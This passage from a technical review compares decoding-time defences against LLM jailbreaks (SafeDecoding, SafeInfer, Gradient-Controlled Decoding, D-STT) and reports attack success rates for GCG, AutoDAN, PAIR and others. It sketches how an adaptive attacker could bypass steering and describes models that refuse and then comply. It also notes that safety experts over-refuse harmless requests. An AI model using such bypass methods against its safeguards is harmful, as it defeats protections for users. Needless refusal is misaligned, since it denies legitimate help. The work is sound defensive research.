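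SafeDecoding then gives each shared token v the score

s(v) = p(v) + α · (p_expert(v) − p(v))

and rescales the scores into probabilities. At α = 0 the scores equal the original model's probabilities, and at α = 1 they equal the expert's. Xu and colleagues use α = 3, which moves three times as far as the expert did, in the same direction. They do this for the first two tokens only (m = 2), after which the original model continues alone.

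### One step with numbers

Suppose an attacker has disguised a harmful request so that the original model is most likely to start its reply with "Sure". The numbers below are invented, but the candidate tokens resemble those Xu and colleagues saw in Vicuna-7B, a small open model. "As" is the start of the stock phrase "As an AI language model".

| Token | Original model | Expert | Score at α = 3 | After steering |
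|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.45 | 0 |
| I | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| Here | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| As | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Both models have the same top five tokens, so k = 5 and all five are candidates. For "I", the score is 0.10 + 3 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.60. The last column shows the probabilities after setting the two negative scores to zero and dividing the others by their total, 2.45. The probability of "Sure" falls from 80% to zero, whereas a fixed bonus of 3 on "I", "Sorry" and "As" would have left it at about 22%.

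Setting negative scores to zero is an assumption, because Xu and colleagues say they normalize the scores to sum to 1 but give no rule for negative ones. Dividing each score by the total of all five would give "I" a probability of 165% and "Sure" one of −149%. A softmax would give "I" 53% but leave "Sure" and "Here" with a combined 13%.

A greedy decoder would pick "I" in either case, and Xu and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding. The choice matters more for sampling. They found that attacks succeeded slightly more often when the sampler drew from a wider range of tokens, because it sometimes picked harmful tokens that steering had made less likely. So at least some of those tokens must have kept a positive probability.

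Steering the second token is important because "I" could still lead to "I can". Suppose the original model now gives "cannot" 50% and "can" 35%, while the expert gives them 90% and 2%. Their scores are 1.70 and −0.64, so the answer continues with "cannot". A list of single refusal tokens would need a separate rule for this step, but the expert's predictions already take the "I" into account.

For a harmless request, the two models should mostly agree, so the formula changes little. However, at α = 3 a token's score becomes negative whenever the expert gives it less than two-thirds of its original probability. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 70% and "I" 5%, and a cautious expert gives them 45% and 30%. Both models rank "Sure" first, but its score is −0.05, while "I" scores 0.80. SafeDecoding would then start the answer with "I", which could quite possibly lead to a refusal.

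Such caution is likely, because Xu and colleagues found that the expert often refuses harmless requests when used alone. On MT-Bench, which rates how well a model follows instructions on a scale of 1 to 10, Vicuna scored 6.70, the expert alone scored 3.46, and SafeDecoding, which combines the two, scored 6.63. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 18% of the time against the expert alone and 4% of the time against SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding may be safer here because α = 3 goes well beyond the expert's own preference for refusing.

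### Mixing probabilities or adding logits

SafeDecoding combines probabilities, whereas ROSE, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding and DExperts combine logits. The same α has different effects in the two kinds of formula, because a difference in probabilities measures how many percentage points a token gained, while a difference in logits measures how many times more likely it became relative to the other tokens.

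In the worked step, "I" gained 50 percentage points and "Sorry" gained 23, so SafeDecoding favours "I". But "I" became only 6 times as likely, while "Sorry" became 12.5 times as likely. Applying the same formula to the logits gives each token a weight of

p_expert(v)³ / p(v)²

With the same five candidates, "Sorry" then gets 64% and "I" gets 35%. A greedy decoder would therefore start with "Sorry" under this formula and "I" under the other, even though both use the same two models and the same α.

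The difference is clearer for rare tokens. If the expert raises a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, the gain in percentage points is tiny, and SafeDecoding leaves the token at the bottom of the list. In the logit version, the tenfold increase is cubed when α = 3, so the token gets 100 times the weight it would get from the expert's probability alone. Small errors in the expert's estimates for rare words can therefore have large effects. Adding logits can also restore a refusal that an attack has made very unlikely, provided the expert gives it a much higher probability.

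Compared with adjusting logits, subtracting probabilities more strongly suppresses tokens the expert makes less likely. It can push a token's score below zero, which removes the token completely if negative scores are then set to zero. Adding a finite amount to a logit never makes a probability exactly zero, though in the worked step it lowers "Sure" to about 0.0003%, which is practically zero. The two methods differ more when the disagreement is milder. In the harmless example above, where the expert lowers "Sure" from 70% to 45%, the logit version still gives "Sure" a positive weight.

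### Why SafeDecoding stops after two tokens

Xu and colleagues decided against steering every token because it could make answers overly conservative and less helpful to ordinary users, and would require running two models throughout the answer. They stop steering after two tokens, which limits both problems.

Xu and colleagues thought two tokens would be enough because an earlier study by Zou and colleagues had found that making a model begin with an affirmative phrase was enough to draw out a harmful answer. Xu and colleagues inferred that controlling the opening could also guide the answer towards safety. This does not necessarily follow, and they saw some answers that first refused and then agreed.

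Their tests on Vicuna gave some support to the short window. Attack success and GPT-4's harmfulness ratings both fell as m increased, then levelled off from m = 2. Results also stabilised at α = 3 or more and at c = 7 or more, though the default c is 5. The harmfulness ratings are better evidence than attack success, which was measured only by searching for refusal phrases. These tests covered attacks in which the model wrote its own opening.

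The method needs an expert whose vocabulary matches the original model's. Xu and colleagues also trained a single expert on refusals from several models, and it worked about as well as separate experts on the three models they tested. *SecDecoding*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, avoids training a large expert by using the difference between two small models, one with safety tuning and one without, to steer a larger model.

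### SafeInfer

*SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) combines activation steering with a model trained to be harmful. The method starts with about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers. It runs the model on these prompts and records the average output of its most influential attention heads, which move information between tokens. The sum of these averages is the "safety amplification vector". During generation, the method adds half of this vector to the hidden activations at the model's ninth layer, which makes safe answers more likely before the model computes any logits.

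The logit-steering stage requires a second model, which Banerjee and colleagues fine-tune on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. SafeInfer compares its probabilities, p_harm, with those of the model after activation steering, p₁. For each token it takes the larger of the two, rescales these values to sum to 1, and calls the result C. The steered score is

s(v) = p₁(v) − λ · C(v)

with λ = 0.99. If the two models agree, C equals p₁, and the subtraction leaves one hundredth of every probability. Rescaling then restores the original distribution, so SafeInfer avoids the rise in temperature that ROSE causes.

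Because the two terms nearly cancel, the formula is very sensitive to disagreement between the models. Suppose p₁ gives "Sure" 55% and "Sorry" 45%, while the harmful model gives them 60% and 40%. The larger probabilities for each token are 60% and 45%, which rescale to 57.1% and 42.9%. Subtracting 99% of these from p₁ leaves −1.6 percentage points for "Sure" and 2.6 for "Sorry". A five-point disagreement is enough to rule out the token both models preferred. Like SafeDecoding's, the published formula has no explicit rule for negative scores.

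Banerjee and colleagues also tested the two stages separately on Llama-2. The unsteered model gave harmful answers to 49% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Activation steering alone reduced this to 24%, logit steering alone to 5.5%, and the two together to 3.6%. On AdvBench, logit steering alone did slightly better than the combination (1.9% versus 2.7%). Most of the protection therefore came from logit steering, which contrasts the model with its harmful counterpart.

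SafeInfer adjusts the distribution for every token rather than only within a short window, so the harmful model has to run alongside the original throughout generation. Banerjee and colleagues reduce the delay with speculative sampling, in which a process that uses less computation drafts several tokens and the full calculation checks them together. An operator must also store a model deliberately trained to give harmful answers and keep other people from using it.

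### Gradient-Controlled Decoding

An operator can first decide whether a request is harmful and force a refusal if it is, instead of adjusting every answer. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) makes this decision using gradients, which describe how each of the model's weights would have to change to make a particular reply more likely. Earlier work on a detector called GradSafe found that harmful prompts produce similar gradients when paired with the reply "Sure". Gradient-Controlled Decoding adds a second test with the reply "Sorry".

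The method needs 20 example prompts, ten safe and ten unsafe. For each prompt, it computes the gradients for two replies, "Sure" and "Sorry". It looks for parts of the model where the gradients of unsafe prompts resemble one another but differ from those of safe prompts, and treats these parts as safety-critical. When a new request arrives, it computes the same gradients and measures how closely they match the unsafe examples in those parts. This gives one score per reply, and the method flags the request only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

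If the thresholds stay the same, requiring both scores can only reduce the number of flagged requests, harmful and harmless alike. Results on XSTest, a set of harmful and harmless questions with similar wording, fit this pattern. The new method wrongly flagged fewer harmless questions than GradSafe (3.3% instead of 7.1%) but also caught fewer harmful ones (91% instead of 95%). On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, it flagged more of both kinds. Requiring both scores cannot explain that increase, so the two detectors must also differ in their thresholds or in the parts of the model they examine.

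Chiniya and colleagues are not entirely clear about how they chose the thresholds. In one place they say they picked the values that best balanced missed and false alarms on the 20 example prompts. Elsewhere they say they used curves for ToxicChat and XSTest, the datasets they used for evaluation. If the thresholds came from the evaluation data, the reported error rates are probably too low.

Once the method flags a request, it writes one or two refusal tokens at the start of the answer, such as the beginning of "Sorry, I can't", and lets the model continue. This is like giving those tokens an infinite bonus, so temperature and sampling have no effect on them. If the method does not flag the request, the model answers normally. The method therefore gives no protection against harmful requests it fails to flag, which made up 27% of the harmful requests in ToxicChat.

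The "deterministically guaranteed refusal" that Chiniya and colleagues describe is guaranteed only for the inserted tokens, and the unchanged model writes the rest. In one of their examples, the model then explains that filming someone without consent is illegal, but it could instead comply with the request.

### What each method needs

| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each answer | Steering window |
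|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | A list of tokens and a bonus | Almost none | Usually the opening |
| ROSE | A reverse prompt | A second run of the model at every token | Whole answer |
| Adversarial Contrastive Decoding | Two trained soft prompts | A second run of the model at every token | Whole answer |
| SafeDecoding | An expert trained on up to 72 refusals | The expert runs for two tokens | First two tokens |
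| SafeInfer | A safety vector and a model trained on about 100 harmful answers | The harmful model runs throughout | Whole answer |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 20 example prompts and two thresholds | Gradients for two replies before the answer starts | One or two inserted tokens, if flagged |

Only the fixed bonus needs a list of tokens to promote, although Gradient-Controlled Decoding also uses preset refusal words. The other methods use a comparison to determine which tokens to favour, so they can adapt to different phrasing and to words that come later in a refusal. Their adjustments to the logits also vary with the request, which avoids the limit that *Sparse Evidence, Decoupled Decisions* proved for a constant bonus.

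All the methods except the fixed bonus need more access to the model than a setting like logit_bias gives. ROSE and SafeDecoding need the probabilities of many candidate tokens at each step they steer, and SafeDecoding also needs a fine-tuned copy of the model. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding feeds vectors directly into the model, and SafeInfer changes its hidden activations. Gradient-Controlled Decoding needs the model's weights, and Chiniya and colleagues note that computing gradients takes extra time and memory. They tested the method only on single requests, so it is unclear how well its detector would work on harmful requests spread over several turns.

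## How much does steering reduce harmful answers when the model writes its own opening?

Refusal steering can sharply reduce harmful answers when the model writes its own opening, but the reduction varies widely between tests. Several research groups have tested one such method, SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues, who developed it, used it to reduce the success rate of an attack called AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B from 88% to 0%. In *AISafetyLab*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced AutoDAN's success rate on a Vicuna model of the same size only from 92% to 66%.

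### The original tests

Xu and colleagues used five small open models from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They tried six jailbreaks. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR search automatically for prompts that work, while DeepInception, SAP30 and Template consist of ready-made prompts. The results for Vicuna-7B were:

| Attack | Attack success, unsteered | Attack success, steered | Harm score, unsteered | Harm score, steered |
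|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 4.70 | 1.12 |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 4.92 | 1.08 |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 4.66 | 1.22 |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 3.62 | 1.08 |
| SAP30 | 83% | 9% | 4.18 | 1.34 |
| Template | 40% | 5% | 3.63 | 1.44 |

The harm score is GPT-4's average rating of the answers, from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). Steering also reduced attack success for undisguised harmful requests, from 8% to 0% on AdvBench and from 17% to 1% on HEx-PHI.

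The tests of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each used only 50 harmful requests, so one answer changes the success rate by two percentage points. Even if all 50 attacks fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%.

The benefit also depended on the model. Llama-2-7B already resisted most of the attacks, and steering reduced the success rate of the most effective one, GCG, from 32% to 0%. On Guanaco and Falcon, the six attacks succeeded 59% to 100% of the time without steering and 0% to 18% with it. Steering worked much less well on the uncensored Dolphin, where attacks still succeeded 24% to 100% of the time, because SafeDecoding amplifies a model's tendency to refuse and Dolphin had little. DeepInception succeeded every time on Dolphin with or without steering, and steering raised the harm score of the answers from 3.04 to 3.60.

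### Counting refusals and judging harm

The attack success rates in the table come from a keyword judge that counts any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as safe, even if steering put the phrase there. Its list includes "As an", which matches "As an AI" but also "As an example", so harmful instructions containing "As an example" would count as safe.

This matters because some steered models refuse and then comply. Xu and colleagues found 31 such answers among 250, or about 12%.

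The harm scores are a useful check because GPT-4 rated the content of the answers. On Vicuna, the two judges' results largely agree. Steering lowered every harm score to between 1.08 and 1.44, so most of the improvement came from less harmful content rather than merely from added apologies.

On Guanaco, the two judges give conflicting results for DeepInception. After steering, attack success was 2% as measured by the keyword judge, but the average harm score was still 2.54. Even if the 2% of answers counted as successful attacks all scored 5, the other 98% must have averaged about 2.5, so many answers that the keyword judge counted as safe were at least somewhat harmful.

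The keyword judge can also miss harm in unsteered answers. Before steering, Template had a success rate of 40% on Vicuna but a harm score of 3.63, about the same as DeepInception, whose success rate was 100%. By the same calculation, the Template answers counted as safe must have averaged at least 2.7. The drop in Template's success rate from 40% to 5% with steering therefore understates how much steering helped.

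A keyword judge can make the opposite error and count a useless answer as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse. In one test of a different defence on Llama-2, it counted 40% of DeepInception attacks as successful, although the average harm score was only 1.16.

### A re-run on newer models

In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested SafeDecoding on two models from 2024. They used a DeepSeek model to judge whether answers were harmful, which avoids the problem with refusal phrases. They also generated answers by random sampling, whereas Xu and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding.

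| Test | Llama-3-8B, unsteered | Llama-3-8B, steered | Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | Qwen2.5-7B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised requests (ALERT) | 4.2% | 0.4% | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 7% | 0% | 42% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 17% | 0% | 28% | 2% |
| PAIR | 9% | 0% | 70% | 14% |
| Jailbroken | 17.8% | 0.2% | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| DeepInception | 23.2% | 0.7% | 84.8% | 1.3% |

Llama-3-8B resisted most attacks even without steering, and almost none succeeded with steering. Qwen2.5-7B was much more vulnerable. After steering, about one in seven attacks still succeeded with each of PAIR and Jailbroken, a set of 500 prompts. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, steering reduced Jailbroken's success rate from 20.8% to 4.0%.

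An attack's success before steering does not predict how well steering will work against it. DeepInception was the most successful attack on the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B, yet steering reduced its success almost to zero. The result probably depends more on whether the expert model detects that the request is harmful. If a disguise hides the harm from both the expert and the original model, both will make a helpful opening more likely than a refusal, and SafeDecoding will have no refusal to amplify. The standard expert is trained on refusals of 36 plainly worded requests, so it may miss a request that PAIR has rewritten as part of a plausible story. Fang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

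Some prompts in Jailbroken also tell the model not to apologise or use words such as "cannot". These instructions could make refusal tokens so unlikely that they drop out of the small set of candidates SafeDecoding considers.

Model judges also make mistakes. Fang and colleagues give an example in which their defence failed to stop a Jailbroken attack. The model misread an encoded request for a program to hack a government database and wrote about painting a nude portrait instead. If the judge counted other misreadings like this as harmful, 13.8% overstates how often steered Qwen2.5-7B gave attackers what they asked for.

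### Why other groups found less benefit

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested SafeDecoding on Qwen2.5-7B, where it reduced average attack success across seven jailbreaks only from 69% to 67%. It raised the success rate of one attack, IFSJ, from 6% to 33%, and lowered the average for the other six from 80% to 73%. On Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, the seven-attack average fell from 88% to 81%.

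These researchers used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, as their main judge. They also had GPT-4.1 rate harm from 1 to 5 for three of the attacks on Qwen. Steering lowered these scores from 4.61, 4.89 and 4.74 to 4.00, 4.49 and 4.72, respectively. Both judges found that steered answers to these attacks were still very harmful.

Fang's and Zhao's groups were each proposing a rival defence, so neither had much reason to make SafeDecoding perform well. Benchmark studies have less of a stake in the result, but they also found more successful attacks than the original tests did. Besides its AutoDAN result, *AISafetyLab* found that steering reduced the success rate of an attack called Cipher from 34% to 13% on Vicuna. However, *SafeInt* (2025), which proposes a defence based on changing hidden activations, found results closer to the original ones. Most of its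 attack success rates for SafeDecoding on Vicuna and Llama-2 were below 20%.

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared 16 defences on Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote the final answers in a system that could also use tools. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand. SafeDecoding cut average attack success across nine jailbreaks from 34% to 18%. Cipher's success fell from 40% to 0%, but DeepInception's rose from 42% to 44%, a difference of one answer in 50. DeepInception had been one of the easiest attacks to stop in both the original tests and the *SafeThinker* re-run, so an attack that steering handles well on one model can still work on another.

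Some simpler defences did better in this comparison. Self-Reminder, which adds instructions telling the model to answer responsibly, reduced average attack success to 6%. In the original tests on Vicuna, the same kind of reminder was far less effective than SafeDecoding, and the DeepInception attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

Steering did not help with undisguised requests, which the models already refused almost every time. On the 200 harmful questions in XSTest, Mia and colleagues found that the share of harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 4.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.7% to 4.2% on Qwen3.5-4B. These changes amount to only a few answers, so they are weak evidence that steering made the models less safe.

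AutoDAN appears in most of these studies, which makes the disagreement easy to see:

| Test | Model | Judge | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Refusal phrases | 88% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 66% |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek model | 17% | 0% |
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek model | 28% | 2% |
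| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama Guard 3 | 86% | 81% |
| Mia and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-mini and manual checks | 76% | 28% |

Differences in the attack prompts probably explain part of the gap between the two sets of results on Qwen2.5-7B. Without steering, AutoDAN succeeded 86% of the time in one test and 28% in the other, so the prompts in the first may have been much stronger. But stronger prompts cannot explain the results for PAIR. In the *SafeThinker* tests, steering reduced PAIR's success rate from 70% to 14%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the rate was lower without steering, at 51%, but steering only reduced it to 40%.

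The choice of judge may matter too, since steering helped least against AutoDAN in the two tests that used Llama Guard 3. However, Llama Guard 3 rated 99% of the steered Qwen model's answers to undisguised AdvBench requests as safe, so it does not simply mistake refusals for harmful text. The keyword judge also cannot explain the 0% in the original Vicuna test, because GPT-4 gave the same attack a harm score of only 1.08.

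The expert model may also be a cause. Xu and colleagues supplied no expert for Qwen or Mistral, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own using the original scripts and default settings. A setup that produces a good expert from Vicuna may not produce one from Qwen. Decoding settings can also change the result. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found that some prompts seem safe only because researchers tested them with one particular setting. Finding the main cause would require changing the prompts, judge, expert and decoding settings one at a time.

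All these tests of SafeDecoding used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about how much refusal steering would help the much larger models that leading companies offer in 2026.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs prompts to get around it. The original tests, the *SafeThinker* re-run and the studies by Zhao, Mia and their colleagues all used existing attacks not designed to defeat SafeDecoding. PAIR normally revises its prompts in response to a model's answers, but Zhao and colleagues generated their PAIR prompts against Vicuna and then used them on other models. PAIR therefore could not revise them in response to the steered model's refusals.

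Testing a defence against only one attack can make it look much better than it is. In the original tests, one of the other defences was a filter that blocks prompts made of improbable text. On Vicuna, it reduced the success rate of GCG, which produces odd strings of characters, from 100% to 0%. AutoDAN, which was designed to produce more natural prompts that are harder to detect, still succeeded 88% of the time.

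SafeDecoding may have a similar weakness. Its code is public, so an attacker can see that it normally steers only two tokens and can train a similar expert to test attacks on. The attacker could then look for prompts that the expert also fails to recognise, or that lead the model to refuse and then comply. Some models already refused and then complied in the original tests, even though nobody had designed the prompts to cause this.

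*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks. SafeDecoding's attack success rates are therefore best read as estimates for people who reuse known jailbreaks. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, but only a test could show how much more often.

Xu and colleagues expected attackers to look for ways around SafeDecoding. They proposed randomizing the steering strength and the number of steered tokens, but left this for future work. Random settings would make the steering harder to predict, but an attacker who can send the same prompt many times needs it to work under only one of them.

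## Does a refusal opening change the rest of the answer?

A refusal opening often changes the whole answer, including the part written after steering ends, because the model predicts each token from the text so far. Steering changes the text the model continues from, but not how it would continue any given text.

### Two claims that are both true

The probability of an answer is the product of two factors:

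P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Steering the opening changes only the first factor and leaves the second as it was.

Suppose a share q of answers opens with a refusal. Let h_r be the share of those answers that turn out harmful, and h_c the share of all other answers that do. The overall share of harmful answers is

q · h_r + (1 − q) · h_c

For any given request, steering raises q but does not change h_r or h_c. Raising q by ten percentage points therefore reduces overall harm by a tenth of the gap between h_c and h_r. Securing a refusal opening is nearly enough when that gap is large, but even guaranteeing one does not reduce harm when the gap is zero.

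Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the model certain to write the rest once that token is in place. The probability of the whole answer is then zero, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and the first is zero. But anyone who supplies the first token still gets the rest of the answer.

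### Giving a refusal to a model without safety training

Qi and colleagues measured the gap using the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which developers had trained to predict text but not yet to refuse requests. They gave each model the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, started each answer with a refusal phrase, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 judge the result.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
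|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the base models' answers with a few words of refusal prevented most of the harmful ones. With the longest phrase, the Gemma base model gave a smaller share of harmful answers than the safety-tuned Gemma did without any supplied opening (2.1%). Since the base models had no safety training, Qi and colleagues attribute the effect to the ordinary text the models learned from, in which a writer who begins by refusing usually doesn't go on to do what was asked.

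This is good evidence that the opening caused the drop. The researchers gave every request the same opening, so the drop cannot come from models refusing some requests more readily than others. Comparing answers that happened to open differently would have mixed up the effect of the opening with the effect of the request.

The exact wording also matters. After "I cannot", the Llama-2 base model still gave a harmful answer about one time in six, and adding "fulfill" cut that by two-thirds. "I cannot" can more easily lead into an answer, as in "I cannot promise this will work, but". SafeDecoding's two-token window can end at about "I cannot", and completing the refusal then depends on the model's own training.

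Steering usually raises the probability of a refusal opening without guaranteeing it. Suppose it makes the Llama-2 base model open with "I cannot fulfill" 95% of the time. If the other answers are harmful at the usual rate, the total is

0.95 × 5.4% + 0.05 × 68.6% ≈ 8.6%

The share of harmful answers falls from 68.6% to an estimated 8.6% without any change to the model's later predictions. About two-fifths of the remaining harmful answers come from the one in 20 answers that don't start with the refusal. The estimate may be slightly low, because those are probably the answers where the model was most likely to comply. If all of them were harmful, the total would be about 10%. The same calculation gives 19% for the weaker opening "I cannot", so steering very reliably towards a weak opening can leave more harmful answers than steering less reliably towards a strong one.

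These figures apply to plainly worded requests. A jailbreak can change both the model's most likely opening and what it writes after a refusal opening, so h_r may be much higher under attack.

### Where safety training makes its changes

If a refusal opening is enough to make a base model look safe, safety training could take the same shortcut. To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. They then fed each answer, token by token, to a safety-tuned model and to its base version. At every position they calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions:

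KL( p_tuned(· | request, harmful text so far) ‖ p_base(· | request, harmful text so far) )

For both Llama and Gemma, the safety-tuned model's next-token predictions differed from the base model's far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once the answer was under way, the safety-tuned model predicted the next token much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment, though they add that it does not explain every weakness of safety training.

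Steering the opening is shallow in the strictest sense. The same measurement, applied to a steered model and its unsteered original, would give a positive divergence inside the steering window and exactly zero after it.

Qi and colleagues give two reasons for this result of training. People who write example answers for training rarely write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. When developers train a model by scoring its own answers, they seldom see a harmful opening to penalise if the model has already learned to open with a refusal.

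*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* adds a mathematical reason why training changes the start of a refusal most. When training raises the probability p of a target token, it pushes up that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. If a base model gives "Sorry" a 2% probability as the first word, 1 − p is 0.98. If it gives "cannot" a 90% probability after "Sorry, I", 1 − p is only 0.10. The push is smaller after the opening because the base model already continues refusals well.

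To check the assumption behind this argument, the paper measured the probability that two Llama base models gave each successive token of existing refusals and harmful answers. In both, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and stayed higher. But the paper's proof assumes probabilities near 1 at later positions, while the paper treats probabilities around 0.5 as high. At p = 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the argument is better at explaining why training favours early tokens than why later ones hardly change.

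In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues found that holding a safety-tuned model's opening tokens nearly in place during harmful fine-tuning kept most of its answers safe, even though the training still pushed the rest of the text towards compliance. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. They then repeated the training with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens and a much weaker one for later tokens, and the rate rose only to 4.6%. On Gemma, the rate after fine-tuning was 81.6% without the penalties and 1.9% with them.

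Some recent methods spread the effects of safety training over more of the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a training method for models that reason before answering, reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and state a decision before it replies. The model's divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. A few tokens still strongly influence the reply in such a model, but they are not the first two, so steering only the opening might miss them.

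### Answers that refuse and then comply

Xu and colleagues found 31 reversals among 250 answers, so h_r is not zero. They call such cases rare, but the rate of 12.4% is within the range Qi and colleagues found for base models, which gave harmful answers 1% to 16% of the time after a refusal opening.

Guanaco's response to a DeepInception attack is one example. The prompt is a request for a science fiction story whose characters invent further stories inside it, with characters at each layer proposing a step towards a weapon for an assassination. With SafeDecoding on, the response opens with an apology and the claim that Guanaco cannot write a story with more than five characters because it is only an AI assistant. It continues, "However, I can try to provide a general overview", and starts describing how the characters might discuss the weapon's design.

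Here the model refuses to write fiction with more than five characters, which is no reason to withhold the design of a weapon, so the second half of the answer doesn't contradict the first. SafeDecoding steered only the first two tokens, probably "I" and "am", and the unsteered model then generated both the poor excuse and the "However". Steering towards refusal words can produce the form of a refusal, but a relevant reason has to come from the model itself.

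A refusal can also fail much later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* found that inserting a short piece of harmful text into a refusal that is already many tokens long can make the rest of the answer harmful.

### Forcing a single token

In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) test how much the first token of an answer affects the rest. They collect 72 refusals from the model they want to protect, two for each of 36 harmful queries, and count how often each token comes first. Their method, D-STT, then draws the first token of every answer from this distribution and lets the model continue normally. It does this for harmless requests too, so it needs neither an expert model nor a detector.

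The first token of a refusal is almost always "I". In this sample, it began 87.5% of refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% of those from Vicuna-7B, and the rest began with "As" or "It". Newer models rarely apologise, but every sampled refusal from Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still began with "I".

Models seldom begin helpful answers on dangerous topics with "I", though they can. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) collected answers to questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. "I" opened most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers, which most often started with "The" or "To". Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern with "I" and "As".

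Gu and colleagues tested D-STT against eight jailbreaks. The averages for three of their four models are:

| Model | Attack success, unsteered | Attack success, D-STT | Harm score, unsteered | Harm score, D-STT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.5% | 8% | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 15% | 2.86 | 1.60 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 11% | 1% | 1.40 | 1.03 |

A keyword judge determined the attack success rates, and GPT-4 assigned the harm scores. Both measures fell, so the forced token changed more than the answer's opening phrase.

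Some attacks succeeded against D-STT much more often than average. ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside another scenario, succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna, 40% on Gemma-2-9B and 38% on Qwen2.5. On Qwen2.5, DeepInception also succeeded 38% of the time and PAIR 34%. D-STT fixes the first token of every answer, so in each of these cases the model wrote a harmful answer after the opening token was in place. SafeDecoding's failures are harder to interpret, because its expert model may have failed to detect the harmful request and so never made a refusal more likely.

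### What the forced token does

Forcing any token also prevents the model from starting with "Sure", which might help by itself. Gu and colleagues tested this by forcing the neutral word "Hi" instead. Under the PAIR attack on Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 88% to 46% with "Hi" and to 6% with a refusal token. By this measure, about half of the improvement came from disrupting the compliant opening. "Hi" accounted for a smaller share of the drop in harm score, which fell from 4.64 to 3.46 with "Hi" and to 1.34 with the refusal token. On Llama-2, "Hi" left the success rate unchanged at 18%, while the refusal token reduced it to zero.

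Gu and colleagues conclude that the refusal token activates a safety state inside the model. Their test shows that the token matters, but not how it works. The base models tested by Qi and colleagues had no trained safety state, yet refusal phrases still made them much safer, so ordinary text continuation could explain part of the effect. Safety training probably strengthens the effect, since the single word "I" conveys much less than the phrases supplied to the base models.

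Longer forced openings added little safety on Llama-2. Forcing two tokens gave the same harm score as forcing one, and forcing four improved it by about 3% but made normal answers much worse. A longer phrase helped the base models greatly. This may be because a safety-tuned model usually finishes the refusal itself, while a base model needs more of the sentence before a refusal becomes the most likely continuation.

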